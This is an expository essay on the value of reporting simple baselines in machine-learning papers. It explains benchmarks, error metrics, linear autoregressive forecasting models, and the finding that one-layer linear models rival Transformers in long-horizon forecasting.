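# Why machine-learning papers should report simple, cheap baselines alongside state-of-the-art models

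## What a simple baseline is and what it tests

A baseline is a reference method that researchers test on the same task and data, and by the same measure of success, as the method they propose. A simple baseline is a fitted method from a much simpler class of models than the proposed one. It is easy to write and takes little compute to run. The standard example is linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs. The proposed method is now usually a deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable weights and often needs specialised chips. Papers that introduce such networks often omit the simple baseline or include a carelessly tuned one. When other researchers later run the comparison properly, the simple method sometimes does as well as the network.

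### Benchmarks, data splits and error measures

The comparison takes place on a benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides into four parts: something to predict, a dataset with a fixed split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the task is to recognise the digit in an image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly. The US defence research agency DARPA made this format the norm in the late 1980s, after years of funding projects that promised a lot but whose progress it struggled to judge.

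Researchers divide the data into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training data, then try different settings of the method and keep those that do best on the validation data, a step known as tuning. They use the test data last, for a final check. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the same order for forecasting. The separation matters because a flexible model can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, re-examined five medical prediction studies, one of which predicted COVID-19 test results from symptoms. That study's training data were Israeli health-ministry records from 22 to 31 March 2020, and its test data came from the following week, with about 50,000 records in each part.

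A model's average error on the test data estimates its average error on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for trusting this estimate: the test data had no influence on the model, each test case is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough cases. Even then, the score may not carry over to another dataset. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that image models tend to keep their ranking from one dataset to another but not their scores, even when the datasets are similar. So a baseline needs to be run again on new data, because a score copied from a paper that used different data may not apply.

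When the target is a number and not a category, researchers measure how far off the predictions are. With $y_i$ the true value in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $n$ the number of cases, the two usual measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

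Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so MAE and MSE can rank the same two forecasts in opposite order. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, give an example in which monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is a flat 11. The other follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The zigzag forecast is better on both measures, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If demand in one month jumps from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but now has the higher MSE (11.25 against 9), because it misses the spike by 10.5 and the flat forecast misses it by only 9.

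Neither number means much alone. The book's chapter *Error measures* notes that an MAE of 15 is excellent when average demand is about 2,000 but much worse when it is 30. A reader needs other methods' errors on the same series to interpret an MAE.

### Three kinds of comparison

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* that a paper needs three kinds of comparison to establish the value of a new deep-learning method.

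An ablation removes one part of a model, or replaces it with something simpler, and measures how much the score drops. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of replacing a learned scheduler with a first-in, first-out queue. An ablation shows whether that part helps inside that model, but it doesn't prove that the whole design is good.

A state-of-the-art comparison tests whether a new model beats the best published results on the task, which usually come from models of similar complexity.

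A simple baseline comparison shows whether a much simpler class of model gets the same score. The other two comparisons can't show this. Every part of a network may help, and the network may beat every rival in the table, yet linear regression may do just as well because the network and its rivals all share complexity that the task doesn't need.

A heart disease study proposed a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and reported 96% accuracy using data from 303 Cleveland patients, ahead of several other neural networks. When Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt the model, it reached 90%, still ahead of the other networks. But logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no questions, reached 87% and also beat the recurrent and convolutional networks used for comparison in the original paper. That paper held out a tenth of the patients for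 testing, about 30 people, so if the re-test kept that split, the gap between 90% and 87% is one patient. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression was more accurate than the Transformer, at 74% against 70%, although it also raised more false alarms.

### The trivial predictor and simple baseline strength

A trivial predictor is even simpler than a simple baseline and learns almost nothing. Ellington and colleagues define it as a constant, or a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. It might always predict the most common class in a classification task, or the training average in a numerical one. For forecasting, the chapter *Low-hanging fruit* in the forecasting textbook recommends starting with the historical mean, the last value seen, or the value from the same point in the last season. Each of these is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. For example, the mean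 is best when demand varies randomly around a fixed level, and the last value is best when demand follows a random walk. These forecasts can be hard to beat, and the same chapter cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value.

Without a trivial predictor for comparison, a poor score can look good. Another study in the medical re-tests used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its own input, to predict which COVID-19 patients would die, and reported an accuracy just over 90%. Only 1.83% of the patients died, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone would be right about 98% of the time, even though it would be useless. A better metric here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.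 The survival-for-everyone rule has an AUC of 0.5, and the autoencoder's was about 0.7. Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gave the rare deaths more weight, and its AUC was about 0.83.

With a trivial predictor at the bottom and the complex model at the top, one can ask how far up a simple baseline gets. Ellington and colleagues call the answer simple baseline strength, and introduced it for an audit of 36 published studies:

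$$\text{simple baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{complex}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here $M$ is the score on the task's metric. Suppose the trivial predictor has an accuracy of 60%, the simple baseline 84% and the complex model 85%. The strength is (84 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the simple baseline recovers 96% of the complex model's gain over the trivial predictor. A strength of 0 means the simple baseline scores the same as the trivial predictor, and a strength above 1 means it beats the complex model. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

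The strength can change a lot depending on the trivial predictor. If someone finds a rule of thumb that gets 80% in the example above, the strength drops to 4/5 = 0.8, though neither model has changed. In one of the audit's tasks, predicting how chemicals change gene expression, the trivial predictor's output has a correlation of 0.862 with the measurements, and the deep model's has 0.973. A simple baseline with a correlation of 0.92 would have a strength of 0.52, compared with 0.95 if the trivial predictor had zero correlation.

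A baseline can also have a high strength and still make much larger errors than the deep model. In predicting the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's typical error is 11.2 and the deep model's is 0.254. A simple baseline with an error of 0.8 would have a strength of 0.95, but its error would be more than three times the deep model's. It would not be an adequate substitute for a chemist who needs the smaller error. Printing the three raw scores next to the strength is safest.

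### Four arguments for reporting one

There are four separate arguments for reporting a simple baseline, and a paper might have good reason to care about one and not another. (Whether reviewers should demand the comparison from everyone is a further dispute.)

One thing a simple baseline tests is where a gain comes from. A new network usually comes with new input features, a new training procedure, a lot of tuning, and perhaps pretraining on other data. If a linear model with the same inputs and the same tuning gets the same score, the network's architecture did not produce the gain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline used this way as an experimental control. A control only works if it gets equal treatment, and Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, advise giving every method in a study an identical tuning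 budget. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) reports that in software engineering research, the published advantage of heavyweight methods has repeatedly shrunk when they were re-tested against a carefully built simple baseline.

A simple baseline also shows how hard the benchmark is. The Israeli COVID-19 study used gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, and reported an AUC of 0.90 without a baseline. Wolfrath and colleagues got nearly the same performance from a logistic regression with some squared terms. The data held eight yes-or-no facts about each person, such as fever, cough and known contact, which allows only 2⁸ = 256 different patients. A model can only assign a risk to each of the 256, and 50,000 records are plenty for estimating the common ones. A benchmark like this cannot separate a good model from a very good one. Eimer and colleagues recommend a mix of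 difficulties for this reason, and running a simple model is the easiest way to find out how difficult a benchmark is.

A simple baseline also shows whether a model's gains justify its added complexity. One paper on predicting death within 90 days of stomach-cancer surgery reported only its best model, a stack of several models, with 84% accuracy and an AUC of about 0.77. Logistic regression got 81% and 0.75, and it caught slightly more of the deaths. A hospital might reasonably pick either. The combined model is a little more accurate, while staff can read the weights of a logistic regression to see why it flagged a patient. Readers of the original paper could not weigh that choice without the logistic regression results. For methods that search for good settings automatically, Eimer and colleagues suggest running plain random search with two, four or ten times the computing budget to see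 how much extra computation it needs to match the more sophisticated method.

Other people can also rerun a simple method. Ellington and colleagues observe that reviewers rarely have the means to build a baseline themselves, but a reviewer, a student or a rival group can check a small script that finishes in minutes. This argument was a large part of Stephen Merity's essay *Backing off towards simplicity* (2017), an early case for simple baselines. Merity, who worked on language models when recurrent networks (which process text one word at a time) were still standard, complained that researchers optimised their own models aggressively but neglected the baseline, often copying its numbers from an earlier paper. Merity thought they did this partly because they feared that a better baseline would make their contribution look smaller. The essay advised taking a fast, simple model, tuning it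 as far as it would go, then adding one component at a time and keeping only what helped. A fast model can be tuned thoroughly, and its bugs are easier to find because it is not powerful enough to perform well despite them.

The essay is also dated. Merity wrote that "just scale it" had almost never been the single solution in machine learning, and then Transformers trained on ever more data took over the field. The complaint about baselines still holds, though it wasn't new in 2017. *Can AI be Easy?* traces the practice of comparing against simple baselines back to Cohen's "straw man" method.

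### What a match does not show

If the simple baseline matches the complex model, that result covers only one dataset, one metric and one quantity of training data. The complex model may still be useful on harder data. The Israeli records had only eight yes-or-no inputs, so they contained almost no complex patterns for a flexible model to learn. If they had included chest scans, a weighted sum of pixels would probably have done badly, and a neural network might have done well. Sometimes both models have reached the limit set by noise in the data, and the match is then evidence more about the data than about either model.

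Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that measured performance supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, and that whoever makes the claim must supply evidence for them. If logistic regression ties a neural network on one dataset, concluding that neural networks add nothing to the problem requires assuming that the dataset represents the problem. Medical data give reason to be wary of this assumption. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, the organisers scored entries by their clinical usefulness, and the five highest-scoring teams all scored below zero on patients from a hospital whose data they had not seen, although the winners had reached an AUC of 0.868 on the training hospitals.

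A model can still contribute in other ways when a simple baseline matches its performance. Ellington and colleagues mention interpretability and scientific insight, and a network may also be useful because it learns a representation that researchers can use elsewhere or handles several tasks at once.

If the simple baseline loses, the complex model may be better, or the baseline may be what Wolfrath and colleagues call weak, meaning hard to interpret or not tuned for the task. The COVID-19 mortality paper compared its autoencoder with other models without adjusting them for how rare deaths were. With that one adjustment, logistic regression had a higher AUC than the autoencoder.

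## How linear autoregressive models and their extensions work

Linear autoregression is linear regression applied to a time series, such as hourly electricity demand. It predicts future values as a weighted sum of the series' past values. It is the standard simple baseline in forecasting, and in recent years researchers have proposed it under several new names with only small changes.

### The lag matrix and its weights

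The look-back window, $L$, is the number of past time steps that a forecasting model receives. With $L = 2$ the forecast for the next step is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = c + w_1 y_t + w_2 y_{t-1}$$

To find $c$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, one slides a window along the training series and writes each window as a row of a table, the lag matrix $X$. The value that came next goes into a second table, $Y$. The series 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 gives

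$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 & 4 \\ 1 & 5 & 3 \\ 1 & 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix} \qquad Y = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 5 \\ 4 \\ 6 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first row has a 1 for the constant, then the latest value (4), then the one before it (2), and the target is 3. Ordinary least squares picks the weights $W$ with the smallest sum of squared errors, $\|Y - XW\|^2$. This sum is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, which means $X^\top (Y - XW) = 0$, and solving for $W$ gives

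$$W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ records how the lags vary together, and $X^\top Y$ records how each lag varies with the target. In the example the solution is $W = (1, 0, 1)$, so each value is one more than the value two steps earlier, and the next forecast is 4 + 1 = 5. Ordinary least squares finds these weights in one calculation, with no learning rate, stopping rule or random seed to choose, whereas a neural network starts from random weights and makes thousands of small adjustments.

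The formula breaks down when some lags are nearly copies of others. Suppose a series moves so slowly that $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ are practically equal in the training data, and the best total weight on them is 0.8. Weights of 0.8 and 0 fit as well as 0.4 and 0.4, but so do 100 and −99.2, and that last pair gives wild forecasts as soon as the two values differ a little. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\|W\|^2$, which changes the formula only slightly:

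$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

In the example, ridge regression gives weights of roughly 0.4 and 0.4. It still has a single solution when $X$ has more columns than rows, even though infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a $\lambda$ so small that the result is practically ordinary least squares. A larger $\lambda$, tuned on validation data, also reduces overfitting.

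Fitting takes little compute. For $T$ time steps, $d$ series and $L$ lags, Yugay and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of $T(dL)^2$ operations. Fitting one series with 10,000 time steps and 96 lags takes about 92 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

The forecast horizon, $H$, is how many time steps ahead a model predicts. In the usual long-term forecasting benchmarks, as set up in *TS-RSI* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026), a model receives 96 time steps and predicts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. There are two main ways to extend a one-step regression to 720 steps.

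An iterated forecast uses a single one-step model over and over. It predicts the next value, puts that prediction into the window as if it were data, and predicts again. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, write out what this does for a model with two lags (and no constant). The second step is

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = w_1(w_1 y_t + w_2 y_{t-1}) + w_2 y_t = (w_1^2 + w_2)\,y_t + w_1 w_2\, y_{t-1}$$

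If the one-step forecast is 0.5 times the latest value plus 0.3 times the value before it, the two-step forecast is still a weighted sum of the same two values, with weights of 0.55 and 0.15.

A direct forecast regresses $y_{t+h}$ on the window without forecasting the intermediate steps, using separate weights for each horizon $h$. *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) lists the computation needed for $H$ separate models as a drawback. Least squares avoids most of this extra computation, because $Y$ can have a column for each future step, and the part of the formula that takes the most computation, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, is the same for every column. Fitting the columns separately or together gives the same weights, because the weights for one step don't affect the error at any other.

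The relative accuracy of direct and iterated forecasts depends on whether the one-step model is right, as Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) explain in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. If the model has at least as many lags as the process that generated the data, both methods estimate the same forecast, and the iterated method estimates its weights more precisely. If the model has too few lags, the iterated method compounds the error, while the direct method estimates the best weights for its own horizon. Theorists mostly favoured direct forecasts because a short autoregression is rarely exactly right.

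Marcellino and colleagues compared iterated and direct forecasts on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, using only the data available at each forecast date. Iterated forecasts usually had lower error, by a modest margin that grew with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, however, direct forecasts beat iterated ones from models with few lags, but not from models with many.

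Green and colleagues prove that, for linear models with two lags and two steps, iterating can reproduce any direct forecast. Neither approach then has an advantage in bias, which seems to contradict the theory. Finding the right one-step weights means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution. But ordinary least squares picks the model with the smallest one-step error, and that is generally not the one that reproduces the best two-step forecast. The result also needs the second lag, because with a single lag the two-step weight is $w_1^2$, which can't be negative.

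Iterating also magnifies estimation errors. A one-lag forecast diverges exponentially over a long horizon only if the estimated weight is above 1, though Moreira warns that even a small error in the weight is enough. If the true weight is 0.99 and the estimate is 1.01, a forecast 365 steps ahead multiplies the last value by about 38 instead of about 0.03. For weights well below 1, the error grows and then fades. If the true weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.85, the multiplier is off by 0.05 at one step, 0.12 at five steps and 0.02 at twenty-four. In Moreira's test on 13 years of Portuguese public IT contracts, Holt-Winters, a recursive smoothing method, missed the yearly total by 426% when it worked in daily steps, while linear regression missed it by 16 to 17% whatever the step size.

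So the choice of strategy is part of the baseline. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison on financial data, uses the iterated strategy for its classical models because their designers intended them to be used that way. Running a classical model with a worse strategy makes the newer model look better than it is.

### A worked example

A series with one lag is simple enough to solve by hand. Let

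$$y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where the $\varepsilon$ are independent random shocks with mean 0 and variance 1. Two steps ahead, $y_{t+2} = 0.64\,y_t + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2}$. Nobody can predict the shocks, so the best forecast is $0.64\,y_t$ and its mean squared error is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. *Forecasting with a Panel Tobit Model* (2021) gives the general form, in which the value $h$ steps ahead is $0.8^h y_t$ plus a weighted sum of the future shocks. The mean squared error of the best forecast is therefore

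$$1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^4 + \dots + 0.8^{2(h-1)} = \frac{1 - 0.64^h}{0.36}$$

If the current value is 3, the best forecasts 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead are 2.40, 1.92, 1.23 and 0.50. They shrink towards the long-run mean of 0 because the current value carries less information about values further ahead.

For comparison, predicting the mean has an error equal to the variance of the series, 1/0.36 = 2.78, at every horizon. Repeating the last value has an error of $2 \times 2.78 \times (1 - 0.8^h)$ at horizon $h$.

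| Mean squared error | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.70 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.11 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| Predicting the mean | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |

At 8 steps, the best forecast is 42% better than repeating the last value but only 3% better than predicting the mean. A paper that compared its model only with the last value at long horizons could therefore report a large improvement on a series that is almost unpredictable that far ahead. At 1 step, the best forecast is 10% better than repeating the last value and 64% better than predicting the mean. Repeating the last value is the better baseline up to step 3 and predicting the mean is better from step 4, so a table covering many horizons needs both. No network can have an expected error below 2.70 at 8 steps, because the remaining error is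 noise.

Results on real benchmarks are much the same. On a dataset of hourly electricity use, Miao and colleagues report an average error of 1.612 for repeating the last value and 0.231 for repeating the value from the same hour a day or a week earlier (they chose the period on validation data). RLinear, a linear model described below, has a published error of 0.219, which is 86% lower than the first baseline's and 5% lower than the second's.

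### Differencing and moving-average terms

An autoregression with fixed weights works best on a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The University of New Mexico's course slides, *ARIMA models*, describe such a series as roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no patterns that are predictable in the long term. Prices and populations drift, and the usual remedy is differencing: modelling the changes $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ and adding them back up at the end. If the changes still drift, we can difference again, although the course notes *ARIMA* say that going beyond the second difference is almost never necessary in practice.

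The second addition is moving-average terms. As Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, describes them, they amount to a regression on past forecast errors. Together with differencing they turn autoregression into ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t$$

Here $p$ is the number of lags, $q$ the number of past errors, and $e_t$ the error at time $t$. The model is written ARIMA($p$, $d$, $q$), where $d$ is the number of rounds of differencing.

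Past errors are a compact way to write a long autoregression. Take $y_t = e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$. The error $e_{t-1}$ is itself a combination of earlier values, and substituting repeatedly gives

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} - 0.25\,y_{t-2} + 0.125\,y_{t-3} - \dots + e_t$$

One moving-average parameter can replace an infinite list of lags. This also accounts for the exception in the US data. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that wages, prices and money have a large moving-average component, so a model with four lags leaves a lot out and its iterated forecasts are poor. Moving-average terms are harder to fit because the errors aren't in the data and can't be put in a lag matrix, so software has to search for the weights step by step. Automatic ARIMA programs also choose $p$, $d$ and $q$, and they are often compared with pretrained forecasting models.

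### Seasonal terms and Fourier features

Many series repeat daily, weekly or yearly. The direct solution is to add the value from one season ago. Seasonal ARIMA does this by multiplying two autoregressions. With $B$ as the operator that shifts a series back one step ($B y_t = y_{t-1}$) and a 24-hour cycle, the simplest version is

$$(1 - \phi B)(1 - \Phi B^{24})\,y_t = e_t$$

which multiplies out to $y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \Phi y_{t-24} - \phi\Phi y_{t-25} + e_t$. Two parameters set the weights on three lags. Moreira gives the full model, which adds seasonal differencing ($y_t - y_{t-24}$ in this case), seasonal error terms and outside variables.

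Lags become unwieldy for long cycles. The alternative is to add waves to the inputs, known as Fourier features:

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right), \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, K$$

Here $m$ is the length of the cycle in time steps. A larger $K$ allows a more jagged pattern. Each wave is another column of $X$, so ordinary least squares still works. OTexts' *Complex seasonality*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, models a series with 169 observations a day and 845 a week, using ten pairs of waves for the daily pattern and five for the weekly one. The waves take up at most 30 columns, whereas a separate average for every point in the week would need 845. In this example, the remaining errors follow an ARIMA model.

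A table of averages also works when there is plenty of data. For a cycle of length $P$, Miao and colleagues compute each series' training average at each point in the cycle, subtract it from the window, apply a ridge-fitted linear map to the remainder, and add back the average for the time being forecast. The gains can be large. One of their datasets holds readings from road traffic sensors every five minutes, so a 96-step window covers only eight hours, too short to show the full daily cycle. RLinear's published error there is 0.526, much worse than the 0.200 from repeating the value from a day or a week earlier. With a daily table of averages, the linear model's error falls to 0.154, and with a weekly table it falls to 0.097.

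### Several series at once

So far each forecast has used one series' own past. A vector autoregression lets every series help to predict every other. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{v} + A_1 \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \dots + A_L \mathbf{y}_{t-L} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the values of all $d$ series at time $t$, $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector of constants and each $A_i$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of weights. With inflation, output growth and an interest rate, for example, one entry of $A_1$ measures how much last month's interest rate helps to predict this month's growth.

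The number of weights grows as $d^2 L$. A standard road traffic benchmark has 862 series, so a model with 96 lags would have about 71 million weights, but the training split has only about 10.5 million numbers. Chen and Wang say the usual remedies are to force most weights to zero, shrink them all towards a plausible starting guess, or summarise the series with a few common factors. They also note a risk in differencing. Some series wander individually but stay close to each other, as two related interest rates might. A model of the changes alone has no information about the gap between them, so it can't predict that the gap will close. Error-correction models add the gap as an extra input.

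Reduced-rank regression is another way to cut the number of weights. It rests on the idea that many series share a few underlying patterns, and it dates back to work by Anderson in 1951, according to *A theorem of Kalman and minimal state-space realization of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2019). It minimises the same squared error as before, but allows only weight matrices of rank $r$ or less, which means that all the forecasts are combinations of $r$ patterns. Yugay and colleagues show that the solution needs only one extra step after ordinary least squares:

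$$W_{\text{RRR}} = W_{\text{OLS}}\, V_r V_r^\top$$

The columns of $V_r$ are the $r$ largest patterns across the series in the ordinary least squares predictions $XW_{\text{OLS}}$. They come from a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into patterns ordered by size. Multiplying by $V_r V_r^\top$ removes everything else from the forecasts. With 100 series and 10 lags, a full matrix has 100,000 weights, while a matrix of rank 3 has 3,291 free parameters.

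Limiting the rank can matter even when it doesn't improve accuracy. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) fits an autoregression to 29 economic series and samples many weight matrices that are consistent with the data. With no limit on rank, 68 to 74% of the samples were unstable, meaning their iterated forecasts would grow without bound. With limited rank, fewer than 5% were. Held-out prediction error was about the same, for example 0.565 without the limit and 0.572 at rank 3, so checking it alone would not have revealed the instability.

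### DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues proposed two one-layer models, DLinear and NLinear, to challenge Transformers in long-term forecasting. RLinear and FITS followed. All four map a window $x$ of $L$ values directly to $H$ future values, but they prepare the window differently. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, worked out exactly which functions each one can represent. Plain linear regression can represent every function of the form $Ax + b$, where $A$ is an $H \times L$ matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of $H$ constants.

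DLinear splits the window into a trend and a remainder, called the seasonal part. The trend is a moving average, 25 steps wide in the original model. Each part has its own linear layer, and DLinear adds the two outputs. A proof of a few lines shows that treating the parts separately doesn't make the model more expressive than a single linear layer.

A moving average is itself a matrix multiplication. For a window of four values and an average three steps wide, one repeats the first and last values so that the output also has four entries, and the trend is $Dx$ with

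$$D = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The window (3, 3, 9, 3), for instance, has the trend (3, 5, 5, 5) and the remainder (0, −2, 4, −2). Let the layer for the remainder have weights $B$ and constants $c_1$, and the layer for the trend have weights $C$ and constants $c_2$. The forecast is then

$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx + c_1 + c_2 = (B - BD + CD)\,x + (c_1 + c_2)$$

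This is one matrix times $x$ plus one list of constants, so every DLinear model is a linear regression. Conversely, any linear regression with matrix $A$ and constants $b$ is a DLinear model with $B = C = A$, $c_1 = b$ and $c_2 = 0$, because the matrix becomes $A - AD + AD = A$. The two can therefore represent exactly the same forecasts, although DLinear has twice as many weights (18,432 against 9,216 for a window and horizon of 96).

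NLinear subtracts the last value of the window from every entry, applies a linear layer, and adds the last value back to every forecast. This makes each row of the overall weight matrix sum to 1. As a result, if the whole window moves up by 10, the forecast moves up by 10 too, which helps when the level of a series changes between training and test data. Differencing has the same effect. The model $y_{t+1} = y_t + \phi(y_t - y_{t-1})$ has weights $1 + \phi$ and $-\phi$, which also sum to 1.

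RLinear subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, applies a linear layer, and then reverses both operations. The rows of the resulting weight matrix again sum to 1, but the constants are now multiplied by $\sigma(x)$. Doubling the values in the window therefore doubles the forecast, which NLinear doesn't guarantee.

FITS applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the input window as a sum of waves, then a linear layer on complex numbers, then the inverse transform, which returns a series of length $L + H$ whose last $H$ values are the forecast. All three steps are linear, so the forecast has the form $Ax + b$. The complex layer has $(L + H)/2 + 1$ parameters for each input wave. FITS can represent every function of this form when that is enough to produce any pattern over the $H$ future steps, which is true when $(L+H)/2 + 1 \geq H$, or $L \geq H - 2$.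 All the settings in the original FITS paper satisfy this condition. The proof leaves out FITS's optional filter, which discards high frequencies to make the model smaller but made it less accurate in Toner and Darlow's tests.

| Model | What it does to the window | Forecasts it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Nothing | $Ax + b$ |
| DLinear | Separates a moving average from the rest | $Ax + b$ |
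| FITS (no filter, $L \geq H - 2$) | Converts it to frequencies and back | $Ax + b$ |
| NLinear | Subtracts the last value, adds it back | $Ax + b$, rows of $A$ sum to 1 |
| RLinear | Removes mean and standard deviation, restores them | $Ax + b\,\sigma(x)$, rows of $A$ sum to 1 |

A results table that lists these models as separate baselines therefore mostly compares training runs of one regression, with and without normalisation. The equivalence doesn't cover every model described as linear, though. In *vLinear*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) call their model linear, but it contains two-layer neural networks.

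### Exact solutions against gradient training

Researchers normally train these models by gradient descent and stop when the validation error no longer improves. But each model is a linear regression on suitably prepared inputs, so it has an exact least-squares solution. For RLinear, one subtracts each window's mean from its inputs and targets, adds $\sigma(x)$ as an extra column of the lag matrix, and solves the least-squares problem.

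Toner and Darlow first checked that training leads to the exact solution. They trained the four models, using normalised versions of DLinear and FITS, on hourly readings from electricity transformers, with 720 steps of history and a horizon of 336. The trained weight matrices were nearly identical to the exact solution. The only visible difference was in the constants of FITS, which barely changed from their initial values because of how its Fourier transform scales them.

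They compared forecasts on eight datasets at four horizons each, always with 720 steps of history. The exact solution was better in 23 of the 32 settings, though the margin was typically small. On one of the transformer datasets at horizon 96, the exact solution had an error of 0.306, while the errors of the trained models without normalisation ranged from 0.310 to 0.314.

When the exact solution does worse than gradient descent, the gap is sometimes much larger than when it does better. On exchange rates at horizon 720, the exact solution without normalisation had an error of 1.392, while a plain linear layer trained by gradient descent had 0.717. That dataset has only about 5,000 time steps for training, and Toner and Darlow used no ridge penalty, so the exact solution could overfit. Early stopping limits some of the overfitting in the trained model. Normalisation can matter more than the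 method of fitting. On another transformer dataset at the same horizon, it cut the exact solution's error from 0.900 to 0.380. The exact solution did comparatively well on the three largest datasets, which Toner and Darlow took as a sign that a linear model may be too simple for those datasets.

A ridge penalty is the obvious fix for the small datasets, and the weights can still be computed with an exact formula. Miao and colleagues fitted RLinear this way, using 96 steps of history and a single processor core, and came within 4.2% of its published error on all 12 of their datasets.

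## Long-horizon forecasting: one-layer linear models against Transformers

Long-horizon forecasting is probably the best-known case of a simple baseline outperforming published models. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups published Transformers that predict hundreds of time steps ahead. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared these models with one-layer linear regressions on nine datasets, and the linear models had lower errors on all nine. Newer Transformers do better than the ones tested in that paper, but researchers still disagree about how much better and on which data.

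### The 2022 comparison

The core of a Transformer is self-attention, which replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights depend on how well each pair matches. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when the window is long, so Informer, Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer use versions that need less. Autoformer and FEDformer also use techniques from classical forecasting, such as splitting a series into a trend and a seasonal part.

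These models had beaten older methods such as ARIMA by considerable margins. But Zeng and colleagues noticed that every non-Transformer in those experiments made iterated forecasts, while the Transformers since Informer predicted all the steps directly. They suspected that much of the gain came from the direct strategy. To check, they fitted three direct linear models: a plain one, DLinear and NLinear. Toner and Darlow later proved that the three are nearly the same regression. All three apply the same weights to every series in a dataset and ignore links between series. The experiments test whether the Transformer adds anything to the direct strategy, but they don't show how much that strategy contributes by itself, because Zeng and colleagues didn't include an iterated linear model.

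Four of the nine datasets, the ETT group, record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers (the grid equipment). Two are hourly and two are recorded every 15 minutes. The others cover the hourly electricity use of 321 clients, hourly road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, weather in Germany, daily exchange rates of eight countries, and weekly US figures on influenza-like illness (ILI). Models forecast each dataset at four horizons, which makes 36 settings.

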